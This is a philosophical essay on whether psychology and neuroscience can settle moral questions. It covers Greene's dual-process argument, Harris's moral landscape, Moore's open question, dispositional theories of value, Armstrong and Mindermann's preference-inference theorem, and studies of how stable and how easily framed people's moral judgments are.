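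Slow reasoning would sometimes lead to deontological answers even if it produced every consequentialist one. Someone who refuses to tell a kind lie, as in Kahane's dilemmas, may well have reached that deontological conclusion in manual mode. According to Premise 3, she should then trust it if the problem is unfamiliar.

Greene expects this objection and answers that deontological philosophers mostly use reasoning to defend what they already feel. In his earlier work, he compared them to Alice, a woman who says she likes men for their wit and kindness but only likes those over six foot four. In the 2014 article, he relies on an experiment in which philosophers and other people considered trolley cases in different orders. Philosophers who first saw a case like the switch were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect, according to which harm you intend is harder to justify than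 harm you merely foresee. Other people did not show this pattern. Greene concludes that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their intuitions.

Lott replies that philosophers also defend the doctrine on other grounds. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms another person as a means treats him as material for her own plans, which is incompatible with a community of free and equal people. Ralph Wedgwood argued that you are more deeply involved in what you intend than in what you merely foresee, so the reasons against causing harm are stronger when you intend it. Lott says that the psychology cannot undermine the doctrine if a defence of this kind succeeds, and that if they all fail, the doctrine is poorly supported regardless of the psychology.

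The experiment shows that the order of examples can influence professional philosophers, which should make them less confident in principles they accept mainly because the principles fit the examples. But Greene would also have to explain why people find Quinn's ideal attractive and show that the explanation discredits it. Lott points out that no data show automatic responses thoroughly shaping arguments of this kind. He does accept the personal force experiment's important finding that people don't fully know what influences their judgments.

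Consequentialists also have to defend their starting points. They hold that welfare matters, that everyone's counts equally, that gains to some people can outweigh losses to others and that nothing else counts in the end. Conscious reasoning can work out what follows from these claims, but it doesn't supply them. Greene points out that everybody thinks it is better to produce better consequences, other things being equal. But he calls it highly controversial that only consequences ultimately matter, which is the claim that separates consequentialists from everyone else. Berker adds that deontologists can in turn accuse consequentialists of ignoring morally relevant facts, such as the fact that a person who dies so that five others can live gets nothing in return.

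Greene acknowledges in his notes that consequentialist thinking could be completely wrong even though it is reasoned, and that deontological thinking could be generally right but badly implemented in our intuitions. In *On the Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience and Dual-Process Theory* (2018), Peter Königs examined Greene's defence and concluded that Greene had not shown how dual-process theory could advance moral theorizing. This seems right for the direct route, because a judgment that responds to an irrelevant factor is suspect whether it was fast or slow. It may be slightly too harsh for the indirect route. If we learn that a confident verdict on a strange case came from a quick reaction trained on very different cases, we have reason to reconsider it, but no reason to expect that doing so will make us consequentialists.

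Greene and Singer care about this partly because of global poverty. People feel that they must save a child who is drowning in front of them, but not that they must give money to save a distant stranger. One of Greene's students found that distance alone affects judgments about whom we are obliged to help. If distance is morally irrelevant, as it seems to be, we should treat the two cases alike, but we could do that by helping both or neither. Almost everyone who accepts the argument decides to help both, because letting the child drown is so obviously wrong. Singer's best-known argument for giving to the poor starts from that judgment, which is an intuition about a particular case.

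## Could a complete description of the brain settle moral questions?

Brain research might fail to settle moral questions only because it is still crude. A scanner that averages over blocks of tissue three millimetres wide misses nearly everything individual neurons do. Suppose the science were finished, and researchers had a record of every brain, neuron by neuron and moment by moment, and knew which brain states go with which experiences. They could work out exactly how much pain Maria felt, whether the physiotherapist sincerely believed he was helping, and how much the session troubled her in later years. What would the hospital's ethics committee still have to decide?

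### Moral facts as facts about well-being

The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris thinks a finished science of the mind would include everything that matters. The Immanent Frame's *The science of morality* (2010) quotes his claim that values are "facts about the well being of conscious creatures". He argues that we have no obligations to rocks because rocks can't suffer, and that we care more about other primates than about insects because we think primates can be much happier or more miserable.

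In *Facts & Values*, Harris (2024) restates the argument of his book *The Moral Landscape*. He argues that values depend on conscious minds, which can do well or badly, and that the states of those minds are natural phenomena that follow the laws of nature. He concludes that there are right and wrong answers about how conscious creatures can flourish, and that science can in principle find them. He pictures a landscape in which height represents well-being. It may have many peaks, just as there are many healthy diets, but some ways of living, such as taking turns hitting each other in the face with a rock, are not on any of them.

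Harris's best argument is a challenge to name something other than experience that matters. If a supposed source of value could never affect anybody's experience, he says, nobody could really care about it. Critics usually answer with fairness or intentions, and Harris traces both back to experience. On fairness, he notes that capuchin monkeys happily eat cucumber until they see another monkey getting grapes, and he doubts that an abstract principle angers them. On intentions, he argues that a man who kicks a puppy for fun may accidentally knock it out of the path of a car, but a mind like his will go on causing misery for himself and others.

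Harris's account covers more than critics often allow, but not everything. A woman might be happily married for forty years to a man who secretly despises her, and never find out. Harris can point to the effects of the deception on the husband. Many people would add that her life went worse than she believed, even though the deception changed nothing in her experience. Harris must hold that they are mistaken, and even a perfect record of her brain would not support his view, because both sides agree about what she felt.

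The philosopher Russell Blackford (2010), in *Book review*, admires Harris's book but argues that it takes its fundamental value for granted. Science may discover what makes conscious creatures better off, but no experiment shows that we ought to aim at that. Brian Earp makes the same point by reducing the argument to three steps. The first, that morality is all about improving the well-being of conscious creatures, is a philosophical claim. The second is that science can study that well-being, and the third concludes that science can therefore show us what is moral.

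Harris (2011), in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, replies that medicine also rests on an assumption about value. Doctors assume that health is worth having, though they can't define it precisely or persuade everyone to want it, and people still regard medicine as a science. Scientists in general take for granted the value of evidence and logical consistency. Harris thinks we may likewise take for granted that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel in partial support. Nagel finds the claim that universal misery is worse than universal happiness as obvious as the claim that elephants are larger than mice.

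The comparison is fair, and it answers the objection that a science may never presuppose a value. But it also implies that the value comes from outside the data. Harris says he uses "science" to mean our best effort to understand reality at every level, and by that definition moral philosophy could count as science too. Nagel's support doesn't help anyone who hopes to derive values from brain states, because Nagel denies that moral truths need physical facts to make them true.

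The assumption that universal misery is bad is also much weaker than the conclusions Harris wants to draw. Almost every moral theory accepts this assumption, because avoiding universal misery is in everyone's interest. Doctors all agree that smallpox is bad for people, but they can't use that fact to decide which of two patients should get the last ventilator.

Blackford's deeper objection concerns a woman who knows which act would maximize everyone's well-being but prefers to look after her own family. He says that she has made no mistake about the world. Harris answers that people often fail to act on what they know. He gives himself as an example: he wants to lose ten pounds and knows how, but he also wants ice cream every day, and his appetite doesn't change the facts about dieting. That is true, but Blackford's woman isn't weak-willed. She wants to know why everyone's well-being should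 come before her family's. Harris thinks "should" only means that some paths lead to happiness and others to misery. If so, science can answer every question that contains the word, but she still has to choose whose well-being to put first, and she can ask for a reason without using the word "should".

### Moore's open question

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore turned this kind of doubt into a general argument. If someone defines "good" as a natural property, such as producing pleasure, a person can see that an act has that property and still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is not a natural property, and so not a property of brains.

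*The Naturalistic Fallacy* summarizes philosophers' three main replies to Moore. The first is that he assumes what he needs to prove, since anyone who accepts the definition will deny that the question is open. The second is that his argument would rule out every informative definition, because a good definition can surprise people who already use the word correctly, and they may sensibly doubt it for a while. The third separates concepts from properties. "Water" and "H₂O" express different concepts but pick out the same stuff, which is why people could wonder whether water was H₂O even though it was. "Good" and "conducive to well-being" might also be different concepts that pick out the same property.

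The third reply is the strongest, and it changes what a defender of Harris should say. In 2024, Harris still treated "you shouldn't lie" as meaning that lying complicates lives, ruins reputations and undermines trust. Moore's test counts against this. A nurse may be sure that a particular lie would do none of these things and still wonder whether she should tell it, and she doesn't seem to be misunderstanding the words.

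Harris would do better to claim that goodness *is* well-being, as a discovery like the identification of water with H₂O. But chemists could make that identification because they already agreed on what they were trying to explain, such as why the stuff in rivers boils and freezes as it does, and there is no comparable agreement about goodness. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), the most influential modern defences of Moore emphasize the practical role of ethical concepts. People use these concepts to decide what to do, and naturalists who believe in moral facts find it hard to explain how a term for a natural property could guide decisions in this way.

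You can see this difficulty without accepting Moore's theory. Moore was a non-naturalist, which roughly means he thought ethics was fundamentally independent of natural science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* notes that he later abandoned his early attempts to explain what a "non-natural" property was because he found them untenable.

### Churchland on brains that care

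Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who turned to neuroscience, agrees with Harris that morality is part of nature but expects much less from brain science. In a speech published as *2016 AAAS Induction*, Churchland (2020) traces morality to the food needs of warm-blooded animals. They could hunt at night, but gram for gram they had to eat ten times as much as cold-blooded animals. They made up for this by learning more, which required them to be born helpless, with immature, adaptable brains. Evolution adapted the brain circuits for a mother's care of herself so that she also cared for her young. In humans and some other animals, this care extends to mates, kin, friends and sometimes strangers. Young animals then learn the customs of their group through the brain's reward system, because approval feels good and disapproval feels bad.

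The hormone oxytocin is central to this account. When researchers injected it into the brains of virgin sheep, the sheep began to mother lambs. Churchland warns that scientists know much less about what it does in human brains, partly because the hormone doesn't readily pass from the blood into the brain.

People often object that such a history can't tell anyone what they ought to do. In *Braintrust*, Churchland answers that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" rules out only deduction, and that people rarely decide what to do by deduction. Someone with a terrible toothache figures out that she ought to see a dentist. A hungry wolf pack weighs the age, health and position of each caribou and picks a good enough target. Churchland calls this constraint satisfaction, in which many considerations of different weights combine to produce an acceptable solution. She thinks most moral problems are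 of this kind.

This is a sensible account of how people reason, and the toothache example works because almost everyone wants the pain to stop. The account works less well when people disagree about how much each consideration should count. The committee member from the earlier example thought that Maria's pain mattered a great deal, while her colleague thought that Maria's refusal was decisive. A complete record would include the weight each of them gave to each consideration, but not the weight they should have given it. Churchland calls it stupid to infer that little boys ought to sweep chimneys because they traditionally do. She is right, but we need a standard for distinguishing stupid inferences from sensible ones, and the history of caring doesn't provide it.

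Churchland, one of the best-known advocates of a biological approach to morality, doesn't claim that a complete description of the brain would settle moral questions. She says in *Braintrust* that she isn't trying to decide whether a war is just or inheritance taxes are fair, and in a speech she says that neuroscience explains only the "platform" on which people build their rules. To choose the rules, she says, people still need negotiation, compromise, good sense and practical wisdom.

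### What people would approve of under the right conditions

The best case that a complete description of the brain would settle most moral questions relies more on what people *would* approve of than on what they feel. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile, because its structure means it would break if it were. Similarly, a person may be disposed to approve of something she has never considered, and a complete model of her brain could reveal this. Dispositional theories of value hold that to be good or right is just to be something that suitable people would approve of under suitable conditions. If these theories are correct, researchers could in principle answer moral questions by running models of such people's brains under those conditions.

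Harris relies on a similar idea when he imagines a tyrant whose cognac doesn't taste as sweet unless millions are starving. Harris says that after the right changes to his brain, the tyrant would see that he had been wrong to care about this. But other changes would make the tyrant enjoy the famine even more. Harris, like anyone who defends a theory of this kind, needs to say which changes count as improvements.

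Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it with a certain kind of approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can vividly imagine every experience involved. He has no stake in the outcome and no passions that favour particular people, and his reactions are consistent. Firth said that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that this observer is so far from human feeling that we can't tell how he would react and that it is unclear why we should care.

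The philosopher David Lewis proposed a more human version in 1989. On his account, to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who desires a cigarette but wishes she didn't does not value smoking. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining as fully as possible what it would be like. In Maria's case, this might mean imagining both thirty years with a stiff knee and having someone ignore your refusal. Lewis accepted that different people might end up valuing different things, in which case value would be relative to some group.

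Suppose the researchers run their model of Maria under three conditions and get the following results. After a good night's sleep, she still condemns the physiotherapist. After vividly imagining life with a stiff knee, she forgives him. After also imagining being each of the next hundred patients whose refusals he overrides, she condemns him again. All three results are facts about her brain, and nothing in the record shows which one counts. A defender of Lewis would choose the last because it involves the fullest imagination, but vivid imagining can also mislead, as when a juror thinks so hard about one victim that she forgets everyone else.

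Ben-Moshe, following Adam Smith, looks for the right conditions in ordinary social life. People want approval, and then want to deserve it. They notice that the people who judge them are sometimes badly informed or have something to gain, so they learn to imagine how an informed and impartial bystander would see them. A society can thus build its own standard without knowing in advance which verdicts are correct.

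Such a bystander might still share the society's prejudices. A slaveholder could be impartial among slaveholders and never think he had to consider the interests of slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who could be anyone and so must consider everyone an act affects. This gives the answer almost everyone now wants. But a complete record of a slaveholder's brain would contain his dispositions both as a spectator for his own class and as a spectator for all humanity. We side with the second because we already believe that slaves count. That belief is correct, and people can defend it with good arguments, but we didn't get it from the record.

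Critics ask how anyone could choose between rival standards without a further standard. This objection doesn't refute dispositional theories, because the same demand would undermine other kinds of knowledge: nobody can justify trusting evidence without relying on some evidence. But people would still need moral argument to decide what the modelled brain should imagine before they run the model.

### Pain and hidden awareness

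Once people agree on a moral premise, facts about the brain can determine what they should do, and sometimes nothing else can. Almost everyone accepts that it is wrong to leave a patient in severe pain when a safe drug would relieve it. Most patients can ask for the drug, but babies, people with advanced dementia and people with severe brain injuries often can't.

In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues published a pain decoder fitted to fMRI scans of healthy volunteers who felt heat on their skin. It distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with a sensitivity and specificity of at least 94%, and its output fell when volunteers received a strong opioid painkiller. The researchers could check it only because the volunteers reported what they felt. The decoder may miss other kinds of pain or fail in a badly damaged brain, and a patient who can't communicate can't correct it. The researchers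 in the thought experiment don't have this problem, because they already know which brain states are painful.

The discovery of awareness in apparently unconscious patients had greater consequences. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had met the criteria for a vegetative state, in which patients seem awake but show no sign of awareness. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her home. Each request produced activity in the same regions as in healthy volunteers. Four years later, a team that included Owen asked a man diagnosed as vegetative to answer questions by imagining one activity for "yes" and the other for "no". He correctly answered questions such as whether his father's name was Alexander. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients who made no visible response to commands followed instructions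 in a way that fMRI or EEG could detect.

These findings changed what doctors and families had reason to do, although nobody had to change a moral principle. Someone who thinks that aware patients deserve pain relief, company and a say in their care now knows that some of these patients may need them. But the same finding can support different decisions, depending on the principle. If a family is considering whether to withdraw life support, awareness may be a reason to continue, because the patient can experience her life, or a reason to stop, if that life consists of misery and she would never have wanted it. To decide, the family needs both to know whether she is aware and to have a view about when it is good for someone to go on living.

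### What the record leaves out

The examples so far concern facts inside somebody's head, but many morally important facts lie elsewhere. Whether Maria's knee would have stiffened depended on scar tissue in the joint, and both she and the physiotherapist could have been wrong about it. Whether a factory's waste will poison a river depends on chemistry, and some of the people it will harm have not been conceived yet, so they have no brains to describe. Harris can accept this because his argument concerns everything that affects conscious creatures, but he then needs a complete description of the world, not just of brains.

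It is harder to tell whether a complete description of the brain would cover promises and institutions. Suppose the physiotherapist and Maria both falsely remember him promising to stop whenever she asked. Their brains could now be in much the same state as if he had made the promise, but a record that went back far enough would show whether the conversation took place. It might also show that the clinic's managers intended their rules to require him to stop, and that everyone there expected him to obey. That would settle what people had agreed and believed, but not the moral question of whether he must keep a promise if doing so would leave Maria without the use of her knee. Utilitarians and defenders of promising answer that question differently even when they know the same facts.

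Conflicts between people would remain even if well-being were all that mattered. Blackford doubts that well-being can be measured on a single scale that covers both an alligator's sensations and a person's sense of fulfilment. But even if Harris had a perfect scale, people could disagree about how to use it. Suppose three patients at a clinic score 2, 6 and 6. The clinic can spend its spare hours raising the worst-off patient's score to 5, for a total of 17, or raising the other two to 8 each, for a total of 18. Someone who wants the greatest total would help the two, while someone who thinks the worst off have a stronger claim would help the one. They disagree despite using the same scores, and more accurate scores wouldn't bring them any closer to agreement.

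Harris calls the well-being of the whole group the only global standard for judging outcomes. He also allows that a strictly impartial society and one in which parents favour their own children might each occupy a peak in his moral landscape. This is reasonable, but it means that even with a perfect map of the landscape, a mother might not be able to work out how much to spend on her daughter's birthday.

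### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Even the claim that the complete record contains each person's own values depends on an assumption. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do. Such inference is difficult because people procrastinate, panic and miscalculate, so they don't always do what best serves their values.

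Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's values as a reward function, R, which gives each possible action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is whatever turns those scores into behaviour, including all the person's biases and weaknesses. Her policy, π, states what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her if

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer can't help. Even then, every reward function fits her behavior, because for any R there is a planner that always produces π, whatever the scores are.

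Consider a woman who always refuses to kill one person to save five. At least four accounts fit her.

| What she values | Score for killing one to save five | Score for refusing | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not killing | −1 | 1 | Takes the higher score | Refuses |
| Saving the most lives | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher score unless aversion overwhelms her | Refuses |
| Saving the most lives | 1 | −1 | Always takes the lower score | Refuses |
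| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the scores | Refuses |

The third account looks absurd, but it comes from a general recipe. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

A person who competently pursues her values therefore behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who is perfectly bad at pursuing them.

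Scientists usually rule out absurd rival explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing two signs takes very little code, so the opposite account is about as simple as the original. Accounts like the one in which she values nothing are even simpler. Every account's program has to reproduce what she does, and theirs add only a few instructions to that, so no account can be much shorter.

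The account we would call correct is probably longer, because it has to separate her values from her mistakes, and human mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, people thought about the last digits of their social security number, and those digits then influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and biases would have to include details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct account is longer, but they call this a conjecture. Their proved results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could rig a language so that the correct account was a single character long.

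A machine that acts on its guess about what a person values could serve that person very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the maximum shortfall under some reward function that fits the person.

People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as a sensible way to pursue it. They call these assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". But what the woman values is a fact about her, and she could be morally mistaken to value it. To infer what is right from her behaviour, we therefore need one assumption to identify her values and another to explain why they are good.

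Her own account of her values may be unreliable, because speaking is also behaviour, and a planner may distort it as it distorts everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently when researchers change only the order of the questions. Observers also differ in how they interpret behaviour. When a psychologist asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour, their explanations differed systematically.

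### Looking inside

The theorem treats the woman as a black box, so the observer knows what she does in every situation but not how she does it. *Learning human preferences* contrasts this with white-box knowledge, which covers the internal mechanism. Our imaginary researchers have white-box knowledge, and it helps them a great deal. Two calculators may give the same answers by different methods, but an engineer can open them and see which method each one uses. Similarly, if nothing in the woman's brain computes scores and then picks the lowest, the researchers can reject the third account. They can reject the fourth if they find that her choices in other situations, such as where to throw a lifebelt, depend on how many people she can save. Both conclusions assume only that a good account of her values should match how her brain works.

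The two accounts that matter morally are harder to separate. Suppose the researchers find one signal that grows with the number of lives at stake and another that rises sharply when she imagines killing someone. The second signal stops the first from reaching the circuits that control action. This is the competition between *c* and *e* in the simple version of dual-process theory. If she values not killing, the second signal is part of what she values and the mechanism has worked properly, but if she values saving the most lives, it is an obstacle. The researchers can describe every connection and still disagree about which account is correct.

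Researchers could compare her with people whose values are clearer. A man who badly wants a spade but is too afraid of spiders to go into the shed doesn't value staying out of the shed. If the woman's aversion worked just like his phobia, that would be some evidence that it was an obstacle too. But a mother's horror at the thought of selling her child might involve many of the same brain mechanisms, and nobody would call that an obstacle to what she really wants. The comparison helps only if researchers already know which cases to compare her with.

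There may also be no single part of the brain that contains her values. The word "values" might describe a pattern that observers find useful for predicting and understanding her, just as "cautious driver" describes a pattern that no single part of the driver's brain contains. If so, the researchers would need a rule for calculating her values from many parts at once, and they would have to supply that rule themselves.

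Armstrong later suggested starting with a person's "partial preferences", according to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*. These are simple judgments that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model she was using at the time, and they include preferences about her own preferences. A procedure would then sort them by level and combine them, beginning at the top. Detailed brain data might make these judgments easier to identify, but someone still has to decide that the higher levels should come first.

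That decision is often reasonable. We could offer the woman a pill that would permanently remove her aversion to killing. If she takes it gladly and says the aversion has always stopped her from doing what she believes in, the second account looks right. If the offer appals her, she seems to value not killing. This is Lewis's test of what a person desires to desire, and it explains why we side with the smoker who wishes she could stop. It gives worse results for a man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of being gay. He may desperately want not to desire other men, but most people who know him would say he needs to be free of the shame.

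## Are moral judgments more reliable in simple cases than in hard ones?

An earlier example supposed that Maria is right in 95% of simple cases and 60% of hard ones. Those figures were invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check hers against. Researchers can test whether her answers change when they repeat or reword a question, and whether other people give the same answers. Such experiments show that people's answers to some moral questions are more consistent, and more widely shared, than their answers to others. We would need a further argument to conclude that those answers are also more often correct.

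### What "reliable" can mean

Reliability in judgment can mean stability, agreement or accuracy. Stability is how often one person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, agreement is how often different people give the same answer, and accuracy is how often the answer is correct. Stability and agreement do not guarantee accuracy. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilos is stable, and ten scales with the same fault will agree with one another, but all their readings are wrong.

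Stability and agreement still put limits on accuracy. Suppose that exactly one of two patients ought to get a kidney, and that a woman who faces the choice 20 times picks patient A 17 times. If A is the right choice, 85% of her answers are correct, and if B is, 15% are. Her answers don't tell us which, but they do tell us that she can't be right more than 85% of the time. The same goes for a group. If 63% of all answers favour A, the group's accuracy on that question is either 63% or 37%. Unstable or divided judgments therefore can't be highly accurate, while stable and unanimous ones may be entirely right or entirely wrong. (If the patients have equally good claims, so that either choice is permissible, nobody is making a mistake and the limit doesn't apply.)

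McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, describe the same asymmetry. Psychologists can show that a way of judging is unreliable if it responds to something that everyone in the debate considers morally irrelevant. They can't show that it is reliable, because that would take a moral claim about which judgments are correct. Even the negative result depends on a moral premise, as Greene's argument about personal force did. But *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this literature, points out that some factors would be irrelevant under many different moral theories. The order in which someone reads two stories is presumably one such factor.

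### Four ways for a case to be hard

A case can be hard for several reasons, and Maria's session with the physiotherapist could be hard for any of these:

- **Conflict.** Her refusal counts against continuing, but the health of her knee counts in favour.
- **Unfamiliarity.** Suppose the clinic could erase her memory of the session afterwards. Few people have ever had to think about whether that would make it better or worse.
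- **Abstraction.** The ethics committee might ask whether anyone may ever override a competent patient for her own good, without mentioning Maria.
- **Factual uncertainty.** Nobody knows whether the knee really would have stiffened.

Uncertainty about the facts can change a person's verdict while their moral view stays the same. Suppose a committee member thinks that the physiotherapist may continue only if the risk of permanent stiffness is above 60%. If a new study lowers her estimate of the risk from 70% to 50%, she will reverse her verdict. Experimenters usually avoid this by telling participants what will happen, so their results are mostly about conflict, with some evidence about unfamiliarity and abstraction.

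### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of stability, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, to find out whether designers of AI tools can safely learn people's moral views from a survey that asks each question once. Participants saw pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another, and each could complete up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks.

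In the smaller study, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many serious crimes they had committed. The larger study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and weight. Most pairs of patients were random, but six appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers switched the patients' left and right positions and reshuffled the features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats.

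Many participants dropped out, and Boerstler and colleagues analysed only those who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. This left 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger one. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 presentations would average about 59%, because 20 tosses rarely split evenly.

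Two of the repeated pairs from the larger study show how the simple and hard cases differed.

| | Simple pair: patient A | Simple pair: patient B | Hard pair: patient A | Hard pair: patient B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
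| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Normal | Overweight |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Average stability was 99.0% for the simple pair and 85.8% for the hard one. It ranged from 99.0% to 99.6% across all three uncontroversial pairs, and from 85.8% to 87.9% across the three controversial ones. On the controversial pairs, some people always gave the same answer and others split theirs evenly. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The smaller study also found a difference, though a smaller one, with stability of 99.0% to 99.5% for the uncontroversial pairs and 89.7% to 95.3% for the others. But only one of the pairs that the researchers had expected to divide people did so.

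Part of this result follows from arithmetic, since hardly anyone can have switched if 99% of all answers over two weeks go to the same patient. The controversial pairs are more informative because answers to them could also have been perfectly stable, with about 63% of participants choosing patient A every time and the rest always choosing B. All the disagreement would then have been between people, but many participants also changed their own answers.

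### Close calls and slow answers

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the switching. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice on a controversial pair than when they kept to it, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair and 11.4 against 10.0 for another. In the larger study, they were also asked to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

The amount of information doesn't explain it either. The patients differ on all five features in both the simple pair above and the hard pair. But in the simple pair almost every feature favours patient A, who would gain 15 more years of life, while in the hard pair the waiting list and working hours favour B. This suggests that conflict between features makes a case hard, and that a case with many details can still be simple. With only six repeated pairs, the evidence is thin.

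Boerstler and colleagues estimated how difficult each choice was by fitting a model to each person's answers. The model gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted features into a priority score for each patient, and converts the difference between the two scores into the probability of choosing one patient over the other, using the same formula as reward models. The model predicts that a person will choose the higher-scoring patient 99% of the time when the gap is 4.6, and about 86% of the time when it is 1.8. On the controversial pairs, people with smaller gaps between the two scores also gave less stable answers (the correlation between gap and stability was 0.43).

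"Difficulty" here means how close the fitted scores were, because the participants never said how difficult they found anything. The test is also slightly circular, because the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If she wavered on a pair, her inconsistent answers helped to pull its two scores together. Each repeated pair supplied at most 20 of up to 600 answers, so this circularity probably accounts for only part of the correlation.

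Even if the correlation is sound, it has two possible explanations. A participant may care which patient gets the kidney and struggle to work out who should, in which case some of her answers are errors. Or she may be indifferent and think either choice is acceptable, in which case she can choose differently on different days without making an error. The researchers didn't offer a third button for "either", which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

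Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate computer model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person on different days agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. The researchers find the small gap surprising, but they used all of a person's sessions to train each model for comparing people, and only one session to train each model for comparing days. The single-session models had far less data and so more noise, which makes people look less consistent than they were. A fairer comparison is with an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule. Models of that participant's separate sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, which leaves about nine points of the real participants' inconsistency unexplained.

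### The same dilemma a week later

Earlier work by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found similar instability in trolley-style dilemmas. They asked 288 people to judge six cases in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and then asked them again about a week later. According to Boerstler and colleagues, between 8% and 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched between saying that the agent should make the sacrifice and saying that he should not. The average was 14%, and another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint of the scale.

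This 14% measures something different from the instability figure in the kidney study, though the two may look the same. Someone who picks patient A 17 times out of 20 is 85% stable, but two of her answers chosen at random will differ 27% of the time. The kidney choices were therefore somewhat less stable than a direct comparison of the percentages suggests.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time to test whether they had changed their answers because they had thought of something new, which would be no cause for concern. If people had found good reasons to change their minds, their new views should have lasted. But those who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were much more likely than others to reverse one again. People who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

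Abstract moral judgments don't seem to be more stable than judgments about specific cases. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared sacrificial dilemmas with the general moral statements in two standard questionnaires, and found that judgments about all of them were about equally stable. This also counts against the idea that judgments about dilemmas are unusually unstable. The finding is compatible with the kidney results if the questionnaires mix statements that nearly everyone finds obvious with others that people find difficult, because an average over the whole questionnaire would hide any difference in stability between the two kinds.

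There has been one recent attempt to connect inconsistency with brain activity. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, scanned 34 people who had to relay the answers to 20 trivia questions, nine times each. The wrong answer often earned them more money than the right one. The researchers tracked the computer mouse and treated a curved path towards one answer as a sign that the other was tempting. People with more curved paths were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.36, and activity in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, rose and fell with the curvature.

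The correlation is weak evidence. With 34 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations of 0.46 or more, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.62. The screen also showed participants how often they had already chosen each answer, so they could simply repeat themselves. And the measure of consistency was entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

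where p is how often the person lies. It is 0 for someone who always lies or never does, 0.47 for someone who lies 10% of the time and 1 for someone who lies half the time. A man who lies whenever it pays and never otherwise may therefore get the highest possible score for inconsistency, although he is following a perfectly clear rule.

### Changing the words or the order

Many things can influence a person's answers over a week, but in a framing experiment researchers change only how they present the case. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas and described the same outcomes in terms of either killing or saving. People were more willing to turn the trolley when they read that this would save five workmen than when they read that it would kill one. In a second study, the order of the dilemmas also affected people's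 answers.

The most famous example is a choice between two programmes against a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One saves 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the outcomes this way in 1981, 72% of people chose the certain option. When they said instead that 400 people would die under that option, 22% chose it. Some critics reply that the two descriptions convey different information, since "200 people will be saved" may suggest that at least 200 will be.

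McDonald and colleagues pooled 109 articles on such effects, with 49,564 participants. The average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the wording shifted judgments by half a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, this would be roughly the difference between 60% and 40% saying yes. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the journals, and many published results were only just statistically significant. When the researchers used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the average effect shrank to 0.22, or roughly 54% against 46%.

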